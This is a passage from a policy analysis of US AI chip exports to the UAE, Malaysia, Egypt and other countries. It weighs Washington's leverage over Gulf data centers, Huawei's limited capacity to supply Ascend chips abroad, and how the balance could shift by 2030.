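These ties carry different risks. Chinese equipment inside a data center could give an intruder a way in, so removing Huawei's hardware improved security. A Lunate shareholding in ByteDance gives ByteDance no access to G42's servers. The shareholdings matter more for competition, because Gulf funds can finance Chinese AI companies that American investors may not. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports, for example, that the venture capital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco joined a $400 million funding round in 2024 for Zhipu, one of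 China's leading AI developers.

Adamson interpreted the UAE's behavior as hedging between the US and China. In November 2024 an Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, said that other countries were trying to learn from "the UAE model" of handling the rivalry between the two powers. G42 cut the ties to China that Washington asked it to cut, while the government that controls the company kept most of the others. This evidence doesn't show that G42 has given China a chip or a model since 2024.

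### Who gained leverage in July 2026

Lawfare argued that advanced chips give Washington leverage because nobody else can supply them in large numbers. It suggested that sales to the Gulf states continue only if they limit their investments in Chinese AI and their governments replace Chinese cloud services. G42's removal of Huawei equipment shows that this kind of pressure can work.

Adamson had proposed a similar bargain in April 2025, in which the UAE would earn better status in the export control system by meeting specific security requirements. BIS gave the UAE better status in July 2026 but published no such requirements. In return, Washington got help in the war, investment pledges and the reported promise about G42's ownership, but Just Security could see nothing new on security or China.

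Washington made this concession when the UAE was in a weak position. The war had slowed construction, and G42 was still waiting for most of its chips. That was a good time for the administration to seek restrictions on Lunate or the removal of Tencent from TAMM.

The July decision is therefore poor evidence that hosting data centers already gives the UAE power over the US government. US companies could have managed without the unfinished campus, so any influence the UAE had came from its money and its role in the war.

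Data centers could add to that influence later. In May 2025, Democrats in Congress, including Senators Mark Warner and Jeanne Shaheen, warned that the United States might come to depend on the Middle East for AI as it does on Taiwan for advanced chips. If the UAE's reported quota were filled entirely with B200s for four years, the chips would equal about 4.5 million H100s, nearly as much computing power as the five largest US sites hold today. The comparison with Taiwan exaggerates the danger, because American capacity will have grown by then and a company can replace a data center within a few years, while nobody has managed to replace Taiwan's chip factories. But losing that much computing power at once would still set American developers back.

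Investment also ties the two countries together, though it is hard to tell how much. When Anthropic, which MGX has backed, filed to go public in October 2026, it listed no Gulf investor because none held the 5 percent that requires disclosure, EnterpriseAM reported. Existing investors expected a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, at which a stake of almost $75 billion could go undisclosed. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf", and that he could not see a Democratic House reversing the policy. Soliman welcomes this, but for people worried about Emirati influence, it is a reason to think that Washington would find it hard to withdraw.

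### What Washington could do after a falling-out

Supporters of the Gulf agreements reply that American companies will operate most of the sites and that Washington can cut off chips and technical support. How much control this gives the US depends on who runs the chips.

| Action | At a US-run site | At a G42-run site |
|---|---|---|
| Delete models and lock out users | The American operator | G42 |
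| Enter the building or cut the power | Emirati authorities | Emirati authorities |
| Block new chips and support | Washington | Washington |

Suppose in 2029 the UAE decided to give a Chinese company large amounts of computing power against US rules. At a US-run site, the operator could refuse, erase its models and shut down its systems from the United States. If Emirati police then took over the building, they would have the chips but not the models or the operator's engineers.

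Chips that G42 owns would be harder to control. The US government could put G42 on the Entity List and stop new shipments, but the chips G42 already has, and the software on them, would keep working. If G42 replaced its chips every four years, as in the Carnegie cost model, a cutoff would leave it about a generation behind after a year. It could take several years for most of its computing power to become obsolete.

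Washington might also hesitate to use its control over US-run sites. The American share of one year's reported quota, 400,000 B200s, would fill about 0.8 gigawatts of data centers, worth about $40 billion at the Journal's price. Shutting those sites down would hurt American shareholders first, and their companies would lobby against it. As US companies build more in Abu Dhabi, Washington gains technical control over more of the computing power there, but it also has more reason to avoid a shutdown.

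Gulf customers see American control as a risk to themselves. Oracle executive Cormac Watters told The National that every conversation now begins with sovereignty, including the question of who has "the big kill switch". Customers who worry about that switch will prefer sites run by G42 or another local company, where the US government has the least control.

If BIS lets G42's exemption lapse in April 2027, it could again attach security conditions to licenses for new chips. It would have much less control over the chips G42 had already imported without a license.

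## Would China supply the countries the US turns away?

Supporters of generous exports accept the risks of building abroad because they think refusing customers would help China more. The Trump administration and Microsoft's Brad Smith predicted that customers who could not get enough American chips would turn to China. David Black, chief executive of the advisory firm BlackBox Research, opposed a total ban on chip exports for the same reason. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* quotes him as saying that "undermining relationships with trusted partners will only push them into Beijing's embrace".

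China will supply the countries the US turns away only if Chinese companies have chips to spare, those chips are good enough to replace Nvidia's, and foreign buyers want them despite American pressure. In 2026 China could supply a small government project, but nothing close to the size of the campus planned for Abu Dhabi.

### Can China make enough chips?

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists on September 17, 2026, that the company had no plans for a full international expansion because it lacked the capacity to satisfy Chinese customers. He said it was supplying limited volumes to several countries with strong demand, which he did not name, according to a transcript from Huawei (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* went further than Xu, reporting that Huawei would offer its new chips only in China.

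Prices and orders support Xu's account. Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, its main new training chip, by 60 percent and blamed tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in Inner Mongolia. Xu expected large-scale supply to begin only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

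The 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000. Matching one B200 therefore takes 4.5 of them. The table converts several orders into 950DTs and compares them with 3.5 million chips, the most that Chinese designers were expected to supply in 2026. The comparison is generous to China because it counts all 3.5 million as equal to a 950DT.

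| Order | B200s | Ascend 950DTs needed | Share of China's 2026 supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's bid to Egypt, if all 950DTs | About 450 | 2,008 | 0.06% |
| US approval for G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 157,500 | 4.5% |
| US agreement with Qatar, through 2028 | 300,000 | 1.35 million | 39% |
| UAE's reported quota, one year | 500,000 | 2.25 million | 64% |

To match the UAE agreement, China would have had to export almost two-thirds of the AI chips it produced. Even replacing G42's first 35,000 Blackwells would have taken about as many chips as DeepSeek wants for Inner Mongolia.

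The November 2026 rule on remote access probably makes large Chinese chip exports less likely for now. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that AI developers must rely more on local chips, according to Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*. Chinese developers that lose their rented Blackwells in Malaysia will compete for the same Huawei chips that foreign governments might want to buy.

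### Are the chips good enough?

Published comparisons can make Huawei look further behind than it is. Tom's Hardware lists the H200 at 4 petaflops (4,000 trillion operations per second) at 8 bits, twice the speed of the Ascend 960DT due in 2027. But the H200's TPP of 15,832 corresponds to about 2 petaflops. The higher figure probably includes the speedup from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some zeros. In the table, the outlet's figures for the H200 and B300 are halved to remove this speedup, and Huawei's figures are assumed not to include it.

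| Chip | Release | 8-bit speed, petaflops | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 (preliminary) | 38.4 (preliminary) |

On these figures, the 960DT will match the speed of an H200 more than three years after Nvidia released it. Nvidia's newest chip is 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's best chip of 2026 and more than twice as fast as the one Huawei plans for 2029.

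Huawei's chips do better on memory bandwidth, so they are a better substitute for Nvidia's for running a government chatbot than for training a large model. The Straits Times reported that Chinese developers already largely use Huawei's chips to run models and Nvidia's to train them, but Xu expects many of them to train on Huawei's 950DT from 2027.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, and says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. Such clusters use a lot of electricity, and Tom's Hardware expects them to compete poorly wherever customers can buy from Nvidia or AMD. A government that Washington has refused can't, so its alternative to Huawei's chips is having none. Huawei's limited output is therefore a bigger obstacle to China supplying these countries than the quality of its chips.

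### What Huawei has offered abroad

In 2025 Huawei offered a couple of thousand processors to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. It offered only its second-best chip because it could not make enough of its better one, the 910C, and after more than a year of trying it had not completed a deal, according to Stan (2026), *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*.

The Egyptian bid, which Bloomberg reported in August 2026, was more serious. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its top Ascend 950-series chips for training and 600 more, either 950s or the older 910B, for running models. It promised to finish in 12 months. The whole system would have about as much computing power as 450 B200s, which would draw less than a megawatt.

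Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo, the State Department began trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. According to elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA*, there was no public sign that the companies had agreed to take part or that Egypt had received a formal American offer. During the visit, Egypt and China signed a joint declaration that covered data centers and semiconductors. Egyptian officials also met a group of American data center developers.

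Egypt is the closest thing to a test of the prediction so far, though the US had not turned it away. Exporters have needed a US license to send advanced chips there since 2023, but BIS presumed approval for most such buyers. Huawei also made an offer, and Egypt seems to have been using each side's interest to get a better offer from the other.

The bid also suggests that a shortage at home limits China's chip exports but doesn't stop them. The 2,008 chips come to just over 1 percent of DeepSeek's planned order. Beijing backs a campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad, and it could spare that many chips for a friendly government whenever it thought the diplomatic benefit was worth it.

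Foreign customers may be able to use Chinese chips without importing them. On November 30, 2026, Huawei Cloud began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). If the chips stay in China, this could be a Chinese version of remote access. It might suit a startup in Nairobi, but it is unlikely to suit a ministry that wants to keep its records in its own country. The service also doesn't increase the supply of chips, so foreign customers would compete with Chinese developers for the same processors.

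### The US warning and Malaysia's change of course

In May 2025, BIS warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips could violate US export controls, which gave foreign buyers a legal reason to avoid Huawei. The administration singled out Huawei's 910C chip. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that no government had openly defied the warning by September 2026.

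Malaysia has come closest to turning to China for chips. A week after the guidance appeared, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national rollout of servers with Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew her remarks the next day. In September 2026 the government had signed nothing but was again leaning toward Huawei, this time for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) sovereign AI project, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026).

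Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's government was worried about the Cloud Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from US companies even when the servers are abroad. It had also chosen Telekom Malaysia, a state-owned company that already works closely with Huawei, to lead the project, 최 reported in *말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토*. American officials objected that Malaysia might process intelligence from foreign governments on Huawei equipment. Malaysian security officials planned to discuss the matter in Washington.

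On November 18, Trump and Anwar announced that they would cooperate on Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud. The White House said an unnamed US consortium would build it (Stan 2026, *‘Whoever wins SI wins’*). Malaysia's communications regulator described American participation only as a possibility, subject to Malaysian procurement rules, and said Malaysia would keep custody and control of the infrastructure (The Business Times, *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*). The US offered $50 million, about a tenth of the project's budget. Huawei could still win some of the work, though the announcement makes that less likely.

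This episode does not fit well with the theory that US refusals drive customers to China. When Malaysia leaned toward Huawei, its companies could still import Nvidia's chips without a US license. The government favored Huawei because it wanted control over its data, which more American chips would not have provided. The US addressed this concern more directly, with money and a cloud under Malaysian law.

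Washington then restricted Malaysia's chip imports, and the Malaysian government did not turn to Huawei in protest. A week later, its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. But a week is too short to show what Malaysia will do if licenses are slow to arrive. Adam Bin Mohamed Rahim, an analyst at RHB Investment Bank, thought cloud companies might buy from several chip suppliers as they expand, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*.

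### What the host countries want

Host governments mostly want to do business with both powers, and Malaysia could lose a lot of business with either. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved about 60 billion ringgit of investment from the US and about 38 billion from China, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Many of its data centers therefore need both American chips and Chinese customers, and Huawei could replace only a small share of the chips.

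Saudi Arabia buys different technology from the US and China. Humain buys Nvidia's processors, while in 2025 Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a data platform, as Lawfare reported. The UAE has moved further toward American hardware, though it kept many of its other Chinese ties. It also hopes to sell AI services to countries that cannot build their own, which will require many of the best chips. Neither Gulf state would gain much by replacing Nvidia with Huawei, which is short of chips, but each has reason to keep Huawei interested because a rival offer helps in negotiations with Washington.

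Brazil, which came under the US license requirement in November, could become the next country to receive such an offer. In June, Mark Chen, the president of Huawei Cloud Latin America, said in Rio de Janeiro that Huawei was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in the region. He gave no timeline and said deployment was still at an early stage in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

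Host countries that want American chips also have a reason to prevent diversion. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export US-made AI chips. It requires no license to import them, and in mid-November 2026 its trade ministry was still checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from Malaysia. Smugglers will not apply for permits, so the system works only if customs officers know how many chips came in and inspect what goes out. Malaysia's planned disclosure of chip imports should help officers know how many came in. The ministry says it is also working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling.

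Malaysian law has not required data centers to disclose their users, but according to The Straits Times, Nvidia's contracts require its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of services. That limit is just below the level at which BIS now says the 2023 rule already required exporters to get a license. But Nvidia profits from the sales it is supposed to police, and Megaspeed was one of its certified partners.

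### Chinese models on American chips

A country that chooses American chips can still run Chinese AI on them. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a bank in Riyadh could buy Nvidia servers under a US license and use them to run a DeepSeek model. The remote access rule would not normally stop this, because the bank would be using the computing power itself, not supplying it to a Chinese company.

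Selling more chips therefore does little by itself to ensure that other countries use American models. It may also help Chinese models spread, since they need hardware to run on. The American AI Exports Program tries to address this by offering chips and models together, but customers who buy the package can still install other models later.

Refusing to sell a country chips would not keep Chinese models out of it. Running a modest model for a ministry takes far fewer chips than training one, and the country could buy that many secondhand or rent them.

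A country's choice of model may still affect which chips it buys later. DeepSeek already runs its latest models on Huawei's Ascend 950 line. A government that builds its services on those models could probably move from Nvidia to Huawei more easily than one that depends on a closed American model. Widespread use of Chinese models would weaken the reliance on American chips that supporters of the Gulf agreements are counting on.

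### How the answer could change by 2030

Huawei plans a new generation of chips every year, and the 960DT is due three quarters earlier than first planned, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to hold 86 percent of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. Once these companies have satisfied most customers at home, they will have more reason to look for customers abroad.

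Suppose China still makes 3.5 million AI chips a year in 2030, but each is as fast as the planned Ascend 980. If the UAE fills its reported quota with 500,000 of Nvidia's R200s a year, China would need about 1.2 million Ascend 980s to match them. That is 35 percent of Chinese output, compared with 64 percent for the same quota of B200s in 2026. If China also doubled its chip output, the share would fall to about 17 percent. At that level, Beijing could supply a large Gulf campus if it considered the deal important enough.

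These assumptions favor China. Nvidia will have something faster than the R200 by 2030, Huawei's figures for the 980 are preliminary, and Chinese demand will grow along with supply. Production is also uncertain because SMIC, the leading Chinese contract chipmaker, has had difficulty expanding output of its advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. US controls on chipmaking equipment could therefore limit Chinese exports in 2030 more than extra sales of Nvidia chips to the Gulf would.

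China mostly won't supply the large customers that the US turns away in 2026, but it could by the end of the decade. Washington therefore has a few years in which it can attach conditions to chip sales without losing many big orders. Data centers that install American chips in 2026 and replace them every four years will choose a supplier again around 2030. By then Huawei may be able to make a serious offer, and the customers' response would show whether they are tied to American technology.
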